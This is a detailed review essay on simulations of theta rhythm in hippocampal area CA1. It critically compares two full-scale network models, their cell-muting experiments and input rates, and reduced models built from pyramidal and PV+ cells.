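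Bezaire and colleagues also tuned the strength of some connections that nobody had measured. They fed a single model cell artificial spike trains with the timing expected during theta, and adjusted its excitatory synapses until it fired at a realistic rate. This put some knowledge of theta into the model, but the rhythm still counts as emergent because they tuned the synapses only to match a firing rate.

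### Firing phases and firing rates

In a living hippocampus, each type of interneuron tends to fire at a particular phase of the theta cycle. Bezaire's group compared the model's phases with recordings, mostly from anaesthetised animals, and found similar phases for five of the seven interneuron types with data. With the trough of the field potential as 0°, bistratified cells fired at about 340° in the model and 1° in the recordings, a gap of 21°. The two exceptions were ivy cells (142° in the model against 31° in the recordings) and PV+ basket cells (357° against 234–271°). The group suggests that rhythmic input from CA3, which the model lacks, sets the timing of these two types in the animal.

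The five matches support the model because nobody had fitted the phases, but three of them are weak evidence because those cell types hardly preferred any phase. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (every spike at the same phase), axo-axonic, neurogliaform and CCK+ basket cells scored 0.10 or less, compared with about 0.75 for pyramidal, bistratified and O-LM cells.

The model's firing rates matched recordings less well. Neurogliaform cells fired 55 times a second in the model and 6 times in recordings, and CCK+ basket cells 54 times against 9. PV+ basket cells fired too little, at 0.9 times a second against 7 in anaesthetised animals and 21–28 in awake ones. A reviewer asked whether the discrepancies shouldn't "be a big deal". Bezaire and colleagues replied that nobody yet knew which rates to expect in isolated tissue, and that a living CA1 probably receives extra inhibition from elsewhere.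 Missing inhibition could explain why some model cells fire too much, but not why the PV+ basket cells fire so little. The rates matter here because the effect of silencing a cell type depends on how active it was.

### When "theta lost" means that the rhythm moved

The team silenced a cell type by muting its output. The cells still received input and fired, but their spikes had no effect on other cells. To measure theta, the team added up the spikes of the pyramidal cells near a simulated electrode, computed the power spectrum of the total, and reported the highest power between 5 and 10 Hz. By this measure, muting ivy, O-LM or Schaffer collateral-associated cells had no effect on theta, while muting any other type nearly abolished it.

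The published results also include the strongest frequency overall. The table below shows both powers as percentages of theta power in the intact network.

| Muted cells | Peak power, 5–10 Hz | Strongest frequency | Power at that frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.8 Hz | 100% |
| Ivy | 106% | 7.8 Hz | 106% |
| O-LM | 102% | 7.8 Hz | 102% |
| Schaffer collateral-associated | 98% | 9.8 Hz | 98% |
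| Neurogliaform | 1.0% | 13.7 Hz | 320% |
| Axo-axonic | 0.8% | 15.6 Hz | 380% |
| Bistratified | 2.6% | 29.3 Hz | 340% |
| PV+ basket | 1.8% | 29.3 Hz | 380% |
| CCK+ basket | 1.1% | 3.9 Hz | 1.1% |
| Pyramidal | under 0.001% | 70.3 Hz | under 0.01% |

Muting any one of three cell types (neurogliaform, axo-axonic or CCK+ basket cells) cut power in the theta band (5–10 Hz) to about 1 per cent of its original level. However, the full spectrum shows that muting neurogliaform or axo-axonic cells left a rhythm at about 14–16 Hz with more than three times the power of the original theta, while muting CCK+ basket cells left no strong rhythm at any frequency. An explanation of theta has to treat these cases differently, since the circuit can still oscillate without neurogliaform or axo-axonic cells but apparently cannot without CCK+ basket cells.

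The team did notice the shift, as the legend of a supplementary figure groups neurogliaform, axo-axonic and CCK+ basket cells as types whose muting moved the oscillation out of the theta range. This is misleading for CCK+ basket cells, because muting them left so little power at the new peak. The same legend describes muting the pyramidal cells as disrupting theta but not gamma, although gamma power fell from about 200,000 to 38 in the study's units.

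The reported frequencies are all multiples of about 1.95 Hz, so only three values (5.9, 7.8 and 9.8 Hz) lie between 5 and 10 Hz. A change from 7.8 to 9.8 Hz is a single step and could reflect a much smaller change in the rhythm. A peak reported at 9.8 Hz may also be the lower slope of a larger peak above 10 Hz, which is probably the case for the network without neurogliaform cells.

Most of these results come from one run per condition, lasting two or four simulated seconds. Chance is unlikely to explain a hundredfold fall in power, but it could easily explain the 6 per cent rise without ivy cells.

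It is also unclear whether the rhythm at 14–16 Hz is a faster theta or a different rhythm that theta had been suppressing. Both are possible in principle, as the switch between PING and ING showed. Muting a cell type gradually would help to decide, because a smooth rise in frequency from 7.8 Hz would suggest a single mechanism. The closest experiment halved the output of all three PV+ types together, which left a strong rhythm at 13.7 Hz. Halving the output of O-LM and bistratified cells together left theta almost unchanged, even though muting bistratified cells completely had moved the rhythm to 29.3 Hz.

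The number of synapses a cell type makes was a poor guide to its importance. Ivy cells supply nearly 40 per cent of the local inhibitory synapses onto pyramidal cells, but muting them made no difference. Axo-axonic cells mattered more, although they supply only about 3 per cent. However, the team never muted ivy, O-LM and Schaffer collateral-associated cells together, so these types may be able to compensate for one another.

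### Changing the connections between pyramidal cells

Each pyramidal cell in the model contacts 197 of the more than 300,000 other pyramidal cells. The team expected theta to require pyramidal cells to excite interneurons, but not necessarily each other. Yet removing only the sparse connections among pyramidal cells had almost the same effect as muting those cells entirely. It left almost no power at any frequency, with a faint peak at 70.3 Hz.

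Doubling the connections cut power in the theta band to 22 per cent of its original value, and halving them cut it to 16 per cent, but here again the rest of the spectrum differed. With twice as many connections, the network oscillated at 13.7 Hz with twice the power of the original theta. Halving the connections made the slow rhythm fade, and the strongest remaining peak, at 29.3 Hz, was no stronger than the intact network's gamma.

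The connections between pyramidal cells are few but strong. *Linking minimal and detailed models of CA1 microcircuits reveals how theta rhythms* (Chatzikalymniou, Gumus and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the model's pyramidal cells receive excitatory currents of about 10 nanoamperes from CA3, 6 from the entorhinal cortex and 10 from one another. Removing these connections therefore takes away more than a third of the excitation that pyramidal cells receive. Theta may have vanished because it depends on pyramidal cells exciting one another during each cycle, or simply because the cells no longer had enough excitation to fire.

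### The control on neurogliaform synapses

The team did separate two such possibilities for neurogliaform cells. Muting these cells had a large effect, which was puzzling because muting the more numerous and closely related ivy cells had none. The main difference between them in the model is that ivy cells inhibit their targets only through fast GABA-A receptors, while neurogliaform cells also use much slower GABA-B receptors. Something slow has to set theta's period, so a slow synapse was an obvious candidate.

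The first test removed the GABA-B component from the neurogliaform synapses. Theta power fell sharply and the oscillation sped up. This result alone could not show whether slow inhibition paces theta, because removing the slow component also removes a lot of inhibition, since a long-lasting current carries a large total charge. The team therefore ran a second test without GABA-B, strengthening the fast GABA-A component until it carried a similar charge, and theta came back. They ran each condition three times, and the differences in theta power were statistically significant.

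Bezaire and colleagues concluded that theta in this model depends on the amount of inhibition, not on the slow timing of the GABA-B current. To match the charge carried by that current, they had to make the GABA-A conductance almost 300 times larger, which no real synapse could do. They therefore suggest that real neurogliaform cells need GABA-B receptors to deliver that much inhibition by spreading it over time.

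The claim about charge is less certain than the claim about timing. The team compared the currents in pyramidal cells held at −50 mV. The charges match at that voltage but not at others, because the GABA-A current reverses at −60 mV and the GABA-B current at −90 mV. At the cell's resting voltage of −63 mV, the GABA-A current would flow in the opposite direction. A conductance that large also weakens the effect of every other input to the cell while it is open. The fast replacement may therefore have restored theta by some means other than carrying the same charge.

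*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) calls a brain region "instructive" if it supplies information used in a task, and "permissive" if it only provides background excitation or inhibition that another region needs to work. Briefly silencing either kind can disrupt behaviour in the task. For theta, the neurogliaform cells look permissive. They fire fast and almost independently of the phase of the cycle, so they supply nearly constant inhibition.

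If so, a constant inhibitory current into the pyramidal cells should be able to replace them. This would be like ablating part of an artificial network by fixing its output at its average instead of at zero. Doing the same for every cell type would show which of them matter for their timing and which only for their average effect, but the team always muted cells by setting their output to zero.

### How removing cells shifts the operating point

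Muting any group of interneurons reduces inhibition, which changes how much every other cell fires. The change also spreads through connections between interneurons. *Alternating sources of perisomatic inhibition during behavior* (2021) reports that PV+ cells in living mice strongly inhibit CCK+ basket cells, and the model contains such connections too. Muting the model's PV+ basket cells therefore removes their inhibition and may also strengthen inhibition from CCK+ basket cells.

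Theta in this model is sensitive to the level of activity even when every cell type is present. The team ran the intact network at eight input rates. At the lowest, 0.20, no pyramidal cells fired. The others gave these results, again as percentages of theta power at 0.65:

| Input rate (spikes per second) | Peak power, 5–10 Hz | Strongest frequency | Power at that frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 11% | 13.7 Hz | 13% |
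| 0.50 | 16% | 19.5 Hz | 112% |
| 0.65 | 100% | 7.8 Hz | 100% |
| 0.80 | 156% | 9.8 Hz | 156% |
| 1.00 | 136% | 9.8 Hz | 136% |
| 1.20 | 102% | 11.7 Hz | 164% |
| 1.40 | 38% | 11.7 Hz | 172% |

Lowering the input rate from 0.65 to 0.50 replaces theta with an equally strong rhythm at 19.5 Hz. This resembles the result of several muting experiments, although no cell type was muted here. At higher rates the rhythm gradually speeds up and leaves the 5–10 Hz band. At 1.20 the band measure makes the opposite error from before, since power between 5 and 10 Hz is as high as in the control although the main rhythm is at 11.7 Hz. Whether that rhythm still counts as theta is a matter of convention. Many researchers use an upper limit of 12 Hz, and by that definition the model produces theta at every rate tested from 0.65 to 1.40. The choice of input then looks less like tuning than it does with a limit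 of 10 Hz.

The team did all the muting at an input rate of 0.65, the lowest that gave theta, so a fairly small disturbance might have been enough to stop it. The team could learn which cell types theta needs more generally by repeating the experiments at 0.80 or 1.00, or by adjusting the input after each muting until the pyramidal cells fired at their original rate. They varied the input rate for the intact network and for one in which all interneurons were alike, but not for the networks with a muted cell type.

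Some direct evidence shows that the effect of removing a cell type can change with the operating point. Chatzikalymniou's group isolated a tenth of the model and found two settings that both produced theta, one with stronger synapses from outside CA1 onto the pyramidal cells and a lower input rate. They then removed the output of all three PV+ types. Theta power fell in the setting where strong inhibition had been balancing strong excitation, and rose in the one where the interneurons were much less active. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* had fundamental concerns about the methods and interpretation of their paper, *Linking minimal and detailed models of CA1 microcircuits reveals how theta rhythms*, so the proposed explanation for the difference may not hold up. The opposite results still show that "PV+ cells are necessary for theta" is incomplete without the conditions of the removal.

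### Is interneuron diversity necessary?

The study's most surprising claim is that theta requires a variety of interneurons. The team first gave all the interneurons the electrical properties of a single type, leaving their connections unchanged. They tried this with four types, and none produced theta. They then turned all the interneurons into PV+ basket cells step by step, changing the strength and number of their incoming synapses and finally their outgoing ones. Theta did not appear at any step. A reviewer suggested that natural variation among PV+ basket cells might be enough, so the team varied the cells' resting voltages, but theta still did not return.

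In many of these networks, however, the pyramidal cells did not fire at all. This happened when the interneurons had the properties of O-LM cells or PV+ basket cells, and again when every interneuron had become a PV+ basket cell. A silent network has no rhythm at all, so it is poor evidence about what theta in particular requires. The networks that did fire had strong rhythms at other frequencies, such as 39.1 Hz with neurogliaform properties and 15.6 Hz at one of the intermediate steps towards PV+ basket cells. These look more like the shifted rhythms in the muting experiments than a loss of the ability to oscillate.

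Bezaire and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and ran the network of PV+ basket cells at eight input rates, from 0.01 to 1.20. The pyramidal cells were silent at seven of these rates and showed only a trace of slow activity at the other. But the outside input excites interneurons as well as pyramidal cells, so raising it also raises inhibition and may never restore the balance between the two. A better test would weaken the inhibitory synapses until the pyramidal cells fired at their normal rate, then vary the input. The team acknowledges that it could not rule out theta at some of these settings, though it expects a smaller range of settings to produce theta than in the diverse network.

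That is a reasonable guess, but it is much weaker than their statement that diversity is "a necessary condition for sustained theta oscillations". Simpler models count against the stronger claim. Some produce theta with pyramidal cells and a single type of interneuron, and *Cell-type-specific contributions to theta-gamma coupled rhythms in the hippocampus* describes a model of theta and gamma with three. These models show that circuits of this kind do not generally need diversity to produce theta, but their cells and synapses are different, so they do not show that this network could produce it with fewer types. The experiments support only the claim that this network, with its synapses set for eight types of interneuron, stops producing theta when one type replaces all eight and the network is not rebalanced.

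### From a list of parts to a mechanism

The reviewers of the original paper thought it identified factors such as diversity "but not really a generation mechanism". In response, Bezaire and colleagues added an account of a single cycle. Pyramidal cells fire most at the trough of the field potential and excite the PV+ basket and bistratified cells, which then silence the pyramidal cells for about the first 60° of the next cycle. As the inhibition wears off, a few pyramidal cells fire, then more, in steps paced by the gamma rhythm. Pyramidal cells also excite one another, which probably helps to recruit the rest, and firing peaks at the next trough.

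The account fits some of the evidence. If pyramidal cells recruit one another, more connections between them should make each cycle shorter, and doubling the connections did raise the frequency from 7.8 to 13.7 Hz. Halving them should have slowed theta, but it weakened theta without measurably changing its frequency. The frequency was measured in steps of 1.95 Hz, so a small change could have been missed.

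This account also leaves most of the cycle unexplained. A cycle at 7.8 Hz lasts 128 ms, and 60° of it is 21 ms. The pyramidal cells recover and recruit one another during the other 107 ms, but the account does not explain why this takes 107 ms rather than 30. It also gives no role to neurogliaform, axo-axonic or CCK+ basket cells, although muting any one of these cell types removed theta. *Cholecystokinin-expressing (CCK+) basket cells are key controllers of theta-gamma coupled rhythms* later proposed a central role for the CCK+ cells, but *eLife* assessed the evidence for it as incomplete.

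The muting experiments show which cell types this network needs, at this level of input, to keep its strongest rhythm between 5 and 10 Hz. Knowing those cell types is not enough to work out the frequency or predict whether another circuit with the same types would produce theta. Theta did not emerge in a later full-scale reconstruction of CA1. Frances Skinner, one of the reviewers who had asked for a mechanism, went on to study the model with Chatzikalymniou and colleagues. They wrote that, despite the perturbation results, "we do not know how the rhythm generation is initiated or controlled".

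## A second full-scale simulation in which theta did not emerge

Bezaire and colleagues had to make many choices where measurements of CA1 were missing, and theta in their model may have depended on some of those choices. Rerunning their code would repeat the same choices, so a stronger test is for another group to build its own model of CA1 and see whether theta emerges. Romani and colleagues built a second full-scale model of CA1, intended for general use rather than as a replication, and looked for theta in it. They found no way to get a steady theta rhythm from the circuit without supplying the rhythm from outside.

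### Building and checking the second model

The team started with 43 neurons whose shapes anatomists had traced and 154 recordings of single cells. They stretched and varied the traced shapes to produce about 2,500 different ones, then placed 456,380 neurons in a digital atlas that follows the curve of the real hippocampus. An algorithm found the places where one cell's output fibre passed close to another cell, treated each as a possible synapse, and discarded some until the totals matched measurements. Finally, the team added the fibres from CA3, which make 92 per cent of the synapses in the model.

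The team checked each component separately before simulating the network. Some of these checks compared the model with the data used to build it. For example, the density of synapses along output fibres correlated at 0.91 with the measurements the algorithm was meant to reproduce. A check like this can catch a mistake in construction but cannot show that the measurements were right or sufficient.

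The model gave mixed results when compared with data it had not been fitted to. The distribution of synapses across the parts of a pyramidal cell closely matched published counts, but the number of synapses that each cell type makes matched poorly, with a correlation of 0.52 that could easily be due to chance.

One check compared a whole slice of the network with real slices. In real slices, the share of CA1 cells that fire rises roughly in a straight line as experimenters stimulate more CA3 fibres, and it jumps to its maximum if they block inhibition. The model reproduced both results once the team sampled its neurons as the experimenters had. This is good evidence that the balance of excitation and inhibition was about right for a single volley of input, but theta depends on the circuit's behaviour over many cycles, which the test did not examine.

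Measurements were also incomplete, as they had been for the 2016 model. The local connections fall into 130 pathways, one for each pair of cell types that connect, and the team could set the strength of only 14 from recordings. For the rest, it used average values from similar pathways.

### How the two models differ

| | Bezaire and colleagues | Romani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 338,740 | 456,380 |
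| Interneuron types | 8 | 11 |
| Neurogliaform cells and GABA-B receptors | Yes | No |
| Synapses between CA1 cells | About 0.44 billion | About 0.82 billion |
| Source of outside input | CA3 and entorhinal cortex | CA3 |
| Input synapses per pyramidal cell | About 14,600 | About 20,900 |
| NMDA receptors (slow excitation) | No | Yes |
| Synapses that change strength with recent use | No | Yes |
| Shape of the tissue | Rectangular block | Curved |

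The newer model is more realistic in several ways, but it lacks the neurogliaform cells because the team had no suitable data on them, so neither model is better in every respect.

The two models are not fully independent either. Both use cell-type proportions, and much of their information on synapse numbers, from a 2013 survey of CA1 by Marianne Bezaire and Ivan Soltesz, so they may share any errors in it. Even so, the newer model's pyramidal cells have over 40 per cent more input synapses than the older model's.

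### Three attempts to obtain theta from CA1 alone

Real synapses occasionally release transmitter without a spike. In the first attempt, Romani's group disconnected CA3 and let the local synapses do this randomly, at rates that gave pyramidal cells about as many small inputs as experimenters have recorded. The network produced irregular activity over a wide band of frequencies. Some stretches contained theta, but always mixed with many other frequencies.

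The second attempt came closest to the 2016 experiment. Each CA3 fibre fired at random around a constant average rate, and the team varied that rate to match how often pyramidal cells had fired in the 2016 model. This gave irregular activity in the beta band (13–25 Hz). The timing of the pyramidal cells' spikes relative to one another showed no rhythm.

In the third, the team injected a steady current into every cell to imitate raised potassium in the surrounding fluid. An intermittent 10–12 Hz rhythm appeared when calcium was at the level used for slices and the current was about 20 per cent above what a cell needs to fire. A stronger current weakened the rhythm. At the calcium level of the living brain, the cells fired sparsely and without coordination.

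A frequency of 10–12 Hz falls within the usual range of theta, so the model lacked a *steady* theta rhythm. The circuit could also oscillate by itself. When the team simulated a constant dose of acetylcholine, a transmitter that makes hippocampal cells more excitable, coherent oscillations built up at 8–16 Hz and were strongest at about 15 Hz.

When Bezaire's group muted the neurogliaform cells in the 2016 model, its rhythm sped up from 7.8 to about 14 Hz, and removing only the GABA-B component also made it faster. The newer model has neither neurogliaform cells nor the GABA-B component, so the 2016 results suggest that its rhythm should be above the theta range. The match is loose, because muting left a strong rhythm in the 2016 model, whereas random input produced only irregular beta in the newer one. Still, the missing cells are an obvious candidate for part of the disagreement between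 the models.

### The input rate in the paper and in the data

To choose their input rates, Romani's group downloaded spike data that Bezaire and colleagues had published with their paper. The paper reports that theta appeared when each input cell fired an average of 0.65 spikes per second, but the files contained about 64,000 spikes per second from about 450,000 input cells, or about 0.14 per cell.

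If the lower figure is correct, it undermines the claim that the input was realistic. At 64,000 spikes per second, a theta cycle contains about 8,200 input spikes, well below even the lower estimate of 21,400 for a living CA1.

It is unclear which figure is wrong. Theta could not have appeared at 0.14 on the paper's scale, because the paper reports that no pyramidal cells fired at 0.20. The stated rates may all be too high by a similar factor, or the files may leave out some of the spikes. The files accompany a figure whose results come only from cells within 100 micrometres of the electrode, although the file descriptions refer to all spikes from all the input cells.

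The discrepancy does not explain why theta failed to return, because Romani's group tried rates from 0.05 to 0.60, a range that includes the lower figure and comes close to the higher one. The same rate would also produce different drive in the two models. A pyramidal cell in the newer model has more input synapses, so it receives over 40 per cent more input events at a given rate, and the synapses differ in strength too. Matching the pyramidal cells' firing rate was therefore a sensible choice, although the interneurons could still fire at quite different rates in the two models.

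### Theta from a rhythmic input

The newer model did produce steady theta when the team supplied a theta rhythm, either through the fibres from CA3 or through inhibition from the medial septum. The septum is a small region that sends fibres to the hippocampus, and many of its neurons fire at theta frequency. Neither rhythm is emergent by the definition used here, but these simulations can test whether CA1 responds to the input as it does in an animal.

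Romani's group made the firing rate of typically 15,000 CA3 fibres rise and fall between 4 and 10 times a second. The field potential in CA1 oscillated at the same frequency. But all types of neuron fired at roughly the same phase, with pyramidal cells slightly ahead of interneurons, whereas in living animals the types are spread out over the cycle. The timing was also too precise. Ivy cells varied by about 11° around their preferred phase, compared with 63° in recordings. The group concluded that the mechanism probably differs from the one in animals.

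CA1 spikes followed CA3 input well at any frequency from 1 to 30 Hz, not just in the theta range, so their following an 8 Hz input does little to explain why the hippocampus tends to oscillate at that frequency.

The septal simulations worked through disinhibition. Septal neurons inhibit PV+ cells, which inhibit pyramidal cells, so rhythmic inhibition from the septum periodically lets the pyramidal cells fire. The team imitated this input by injecting an 8 Hz inhibitory current into only the PV+ cells, while a steady current kept every cell near or above threshold. CA1 showed weak, irregular beta activity before the rhythmic current began and strong theta afterwards.

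This time the cells split into two groups. Pyramidal, ivy and CCK+ basket cells fired around the trough and rising phase of the field potential, and the three PV+ types fired near its peak. Pyramidal, ivy and axo-axonic cells matched recordings closely, while bistratified cells and both kinds of basket cell were off by more than 90°. Romani's group judged septal input more compatible with the animal data than CA3 input, which seems fair, though both matched the data only partially.

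The comparison is also uneven. At the calcium level of a living brain, CA3 input produced a theta signal about a thousand times weaker than at the level used for slices, because pyramidal cells hardly ever fired. The septal simulations succeeded at the living-brain level, but they included the steady background current, which the description of the CA3 simulations does not mention. CA3 input might have produced a stronger theta signal with that current.

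### Where theta originates

Researchers disagree about whether a model of isolated CA1 should produce theta. In 2009 Goutagny, Jackson and Williams reported theta in a hippocampus removed from the brain, and in CA1 after they had separated it from CA3. Modellers, including Bezaire's group, have since assumed that an isolated CA1 should produce theta.

Romani and colleagues question that target. The same laboratory later found that inactivating the subiculum, a neighbouring region, abolished the 5 Hz theta in CA1 and left a 2.5 Hz oscillation that matched the one in CA3. If the 2009 experiment had left the subiculum attached to CA1, the subiculum may have supplied the theta. In that case the newer model would be right not to produce theta, and the 2016 model would have reproduced a rhythm that isolated CA1 does not generate. This argument depends on a guess about how the experimenters cut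 the tissue. Even if the guess is right and CA1 cannot produce theta alone, theta could still arise within the hippocampus through interactions between its regions.

The rival view is that the septum sets the rhythm. *Linking temporal coordination of hippocampal activity to memory function* (Etter, Carmichael and Williams, 2023) reviews the evidence. Damaging or inactivating the septum greatly reduces theta in living animals, but this would also happen if the septum merely kept the hippocampus active enough to oscillate. Experiments that alter the septum's timing provide stronger evidence. Cooling the septum, which slows its activity, lowers the frequency of theta as well as its power, and stimulating its PV+ neurons rhythmically makes the hippocampus follow. However, hippocampal activity can also drive a theta rhythm in septal neurons in isolated tissue. Etter and colleagues conclude that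 theta emerges from the interaction of local pacemakers and outside rhythms.

In *A Model of the CA1 Field Rhythms*, Mysin (2021) makes a more specific objection to the idea that theta arises within the hippocampus. In freely behaving animals, only about 1 per cent of CA1 pyramidal cells fire in any one theta cycle. In models that rely on synchronisation within the hippocampus, the share is close to 100 per cent, because the pyramidal cells synchronise by exciting one another. These models may therefore describe a real phenomenon in isolated tissue but not theta in freely behaving animals.

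The objection applies to the main version of the 2016 model. Its pyramidal cells fired 6 times a second on average during a 7.8 Hz rhythm, or about 0.8 spikes per cell per cycle. The objection may not apply to the version with stronger inhibition, in which only 1 per cent of the pyramidal cells were active. Bezaire's group said this matched firing during theta in living animals but did not publish the data.

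It is unclear how the same mechanism could work with so few active cells. Theta in the model vanished without the connections between pyramidal cells. Each pyramidal cell receives an average of 197 of these connections, which in the main version deliver nearly 1,200 spikes per second. With 1 per cent of cells firing 1.8 times a second, and assuming those cells are scattered at random, the connections would deliver three or four spikes per second. If theta persists in the sparser version, something else is probably sustaining it.

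Mysin's own model, with 9,000 pyramidal cells, avoids the problem by taking theta from rhythmic CA3 and septal inputs. It can show how CA1 might respond to such inputs, but it cannot help decide where theta starts, because the modeller put the rhythm in. The same is true of *A dynamical computational model of theta generation in hippocampal circuits*, in which Vardalakis, Aussel and colleagues (2024) represent the septum by 250 abstract oscillators. Modellers who agree on a septal source can still disagree about the route to CA1. Vardalakis and colleagues send the rhythm through the entorhinal cortex, citing earlier simulations in which the direct connection from septum to CA1 was not essential.

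A model that produces theta from one source is weak evidence against other sources. *Multiple mechanisms of theta rhythm generation in a model of the hippocampus* (Hummos and Nair, 2015) presents a single model of CA3 that could produce theta in four ways.

### What matching the parts leaves undetermined

Both full-scale models match many measurements, yet random input produces steady theta in one and irregular beta in the other. The measurements used to build them are therefore not enough to determine whether CA1 produces theta. More checks of the same kind might not help much, because a network's rhythm depends on balances between large totals, and modest errors in many components can shift those balances a lot.

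In the 2016 model, for example, modellers could estimate the inhibition onto a pyramidal cell by counting either the output terminals of interneurons or the inhibitory synapses on the pyramidal cell itself. The two methods gave different answers. The network fired vigorously under the first estimate, but 99 per cent of its pyramidal cells were silent under the second. A modeller could defend either network as faithful to the anatomy.

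The second simulation makes the argument that theta follows from the known structure of CA1 much weaker. Before 2024, that argument could rest on the fact that nobody had deliberately tuned the circuit to produce theta. But the second model does not refute the first, because it omits cells that were necessary for theta in the first. The two models differ in at least nine respects, and the published comparison does not show which differences matter.

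Researchers can narrow this down because both groups shared their work. *Gather your neurons and model together* (Diamantaki and Papoutsi, 2024) describes the newer model as intended for the whole hippocampus community, and its builders have published the circuit, the simulation inputs and instructions for adding a cell type. Romani's group has already benefited from the 2016 model's spike times, which revealed a discrepancy with the input rate of 0.65 given in the paper. With only the paper's text, the group would have had to accept that rate.

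The next step would be to test the differences between the two models one at a time. Running the 2016 model with synapses that weaken with use, as real synapses are known to do, would show whether its theta persists. Giving the newer model neurogliaform cells, with and without GABA-B receptors, would test whether its rhythm is too fast because it lacks them.

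## Reducing a detailed simulation to a small model

Comparing the two full-scale models of CA1 has not revealed what theta depends on. Another approach is reduction, in which a researcher looks for the few features that are enough to reproduce a phenomenon, builds a small model from them, and checks whether the same features produce it in the detailed system. A small model runs fast enough for thousands of simulations, which would be impractical with a full-scale one. Checking the detailed system is harder, because a small model can produce the right rhythm by a different mechanism.

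### Theta from adaptation and rebound

Ferguson, Chatzikalymniou and Skinner (2017), in *Combining Theory, Model, and Experiment to Explain How Intrinsic Theta Rhythms*, tried to explain the theta rhythm that appears in a whole hippocampus kept alive outside the brain. They estimated that about a cubic millimetre of CA1, with roughly 30,000 pyramidal cells, is enough to generate it. A scaling rule let them use 10,000 pyramidal cells instead, along with 500 PV+ cells and no other interneurons.

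Their neurons have no shape. Two equations describe each one:

C · dV/dt = k(V − v_r)(V − v_t) − u + I

du/dt = a[b(V − v_r) − u]

Here V is the voltage, v_r its resting value, v_t the threshold, k a scaling factor and I the total input. The variable u is a slow current that opposes firing when positive. Each time a pyramidal cell fires, the program resets V and raises u by 10 picoamperes (pA). This extra current fades over about 830 ms (1/a).

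The build-up of u causes spike-frequency adaptation, in which a cell fires more and more slowly under a steady input. In a network of only pyramidal cells, a few cells fire and excite others, and activity spreads until most of the network is firing. Meanwhile, u builds up in every active cell until the firing stops. Once u has faded enough, the outside drive can start the next burst. The build-up and fading of u are slow enough to set theta's period, whereas the synapses in the delay equation are too fast.

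One such network had a 3.1 Hz rhythm, but too many of its cells fired. In the pyramidal-only networks that produced theta under steady drive, over 90 per cent of the cells fired in each cycle, compared with probably 20 per cent or less in the tissue. Adding PV+ cells to the 3.1 Hz network brought the share below 20 per cent and raised the frequency to 6.7 Hz, with no change in the outside drive.

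Ferguson and colleagues attribute the faster rhythm to post-inhibitory rebound, in which a cell fires because inhibition has just ended. While inhibition holds V below its resting value, the term b(V − v_r) is negative and slowly pulls u below zero. A negative u pushes the cell towards firing, and this push outlasts the inhibition.

It is less clear that rebound triggers the spikes during theta. Chatzikalymniou and colleagues later found that pyramidal cells in the model could fire just before an inhibitory current as well as just after one, and concluded that inhibition was not specifically causing the spikes. An *eLife* reviewer argued instead, from the same traces, that several rounds of inhibition build up a rebound that finally produces a spike.

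Under these equations, a gradual build-up is more likely than a response to a single pulse. Inhibition that holds a cell 10 mV below rest for 20 ms changes u by only about 0.7 pA, while the random input to these cells fluctuates by roughly 10–30 pA. But changes in u fade slowly, so the effects of several pulses can add up. Resetting u to zero mid-run, without changing the voltage, would show how much the next burst depends on u.

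### Which version of the network fits the tissue

Ferguson and colleagues ran nearly 6,000 simulations, many of which varied how likely the two cell types were to contact each other. Theta appeared over a wide range of settings, but the cells' activity differed greatly. The table compares two of the networks with recordings from the isolated hippocampus.

| | 40% chance of a pyramidal–PV+ connection | 2% chance of a pyramidal–PV+ connection | Recordings |
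|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 10 Hz | 8.3 Hz | 3–12 Hz |
| Pyramidal cells active per cycle | 0.5% | 5% | 20% or less |
| PV+ cells active per cycle | 55% | 11% | Most |
| Excitatory current to a PV+ cell | 700 pA | 300 pA | Up to 1,000 pA |
| Inhibitory current to a PV+ cell | 1,800 pA | 275 pA | About 200 pA |

In the recordings, PV+ cells receive more excitation than inhibition, so the team preferred the networks with few connections from pyramidal to PV+ cells and predicted that real PV+ cells are more likely to contact pyramidal cells than the reverse. But the preferred networks match the measured firing less well, because their PV+ cells miss nearly nine cycles in ten. The team acknowledges that PV+ cells fire too little in the model. Neither kind of network reproduces the tissue well enough to settle its balance of currents and firing.

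### Ten thousand variants of the pyramidal cell

All the pyramidal cells in the 2017 network had identical properties. To find out how much those properties matter, Skinner, Rich and colleagues (2021), in *A Hypothesis for Theta Rhythm Frequency Control in CA1 Microcircuits*, created 10,000 variants by changing four parameters in the cell's equations. They measured three features of each variant:

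- **Rheobase** is the smallest steady current that makes the cell fire, 4 pA in the original cell.
- **Rebound** is the weakest one-second inhibitory current that produces a spike when it ends, 5 pA in the original.
- **Adaptation** is the difference between how steeply the cell's initial and final firing rates rise with input, 0.46 Hz per pA in the original.

The team then built networks from cells with low, medium or high values of each of the three features. Suitable cells existed for 21 of the 27 combinations, and 14 of the resulting networks had a clear rhythm. Skinner and colleagues concluded that rheobase controls the frequency and power of the rhythm more than the other two features.

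The frequencies that Chatzikalymniou and colleagues report for these networks support this for adaptation. With the other two features at medium values, changing adaptation from low to high lowered the frequency only from 13.6 to 12.8 Hz. Raising rheobase from medium to high increased it from 13.2 to 15.8 Hz, and lowering rheobase abolished the rhythm. The comparison with rebound is less clear, because the frequency varied between 9.6 and 13.8 Hz across rebound's three ranges. All three features also depend on the same four parameters, so a network with a different rheobase may differ in other ways that affect its rhythm.

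Many of these rhythms are also too fast for theta. The network oscillated at 12.2 Hz with the original cells, and 9 of the 14 rhythmic networks oscillated above 12 Hz. Three of the other five had almost lost their rhythm. The test shows that the network keeps oscillating when its cells vary, but it is much weaker evidence that it does so at theta frequency.

Skinner and colleagues also calculated how a pulse of inhibition shifts a pyramidal cell's next spike. In cells from a 9.6 Hz network, the pulse could only delay the spike, but in cells from a 13 Hz network it could also bring the spike forward, depending on when the pulse arrived. They propose "inhibition-based tuning", in which the pyramidal cells start each burst and a joint pulse from the PV+ cells adjusts the timing of the next one. Under this hypothesis, inhibition affects the timing of the bursts even if rebound does not directly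 trigger the spikes.

### Do two cell types suffice?

The two-type network produced theta, but the 2016 full-scale model lost it when Bezaire and colleagues turned all its interneurons into PV+ basket cells. These results are compatible because Ferguson and colleagues searched many connection settings for theta, while the 2016 team tested only one in the fully converted network.

Several differences between the models could explain why one oscillated and the other did not:

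| | Two-type model | Full-scale model |
|---|---|---|
| Rheobase of a pyramidal cell | 4 pA | 250 pA |
| Adaptation in pyramidal cells | Strong | Not apparent |
| Strength of a connection between pyramidal cells | At most 0.094 nS | 70 nS |
| Outside input to a pyramidal cell | Fluctuations of about 10–30 pA | About 16,000 pA |
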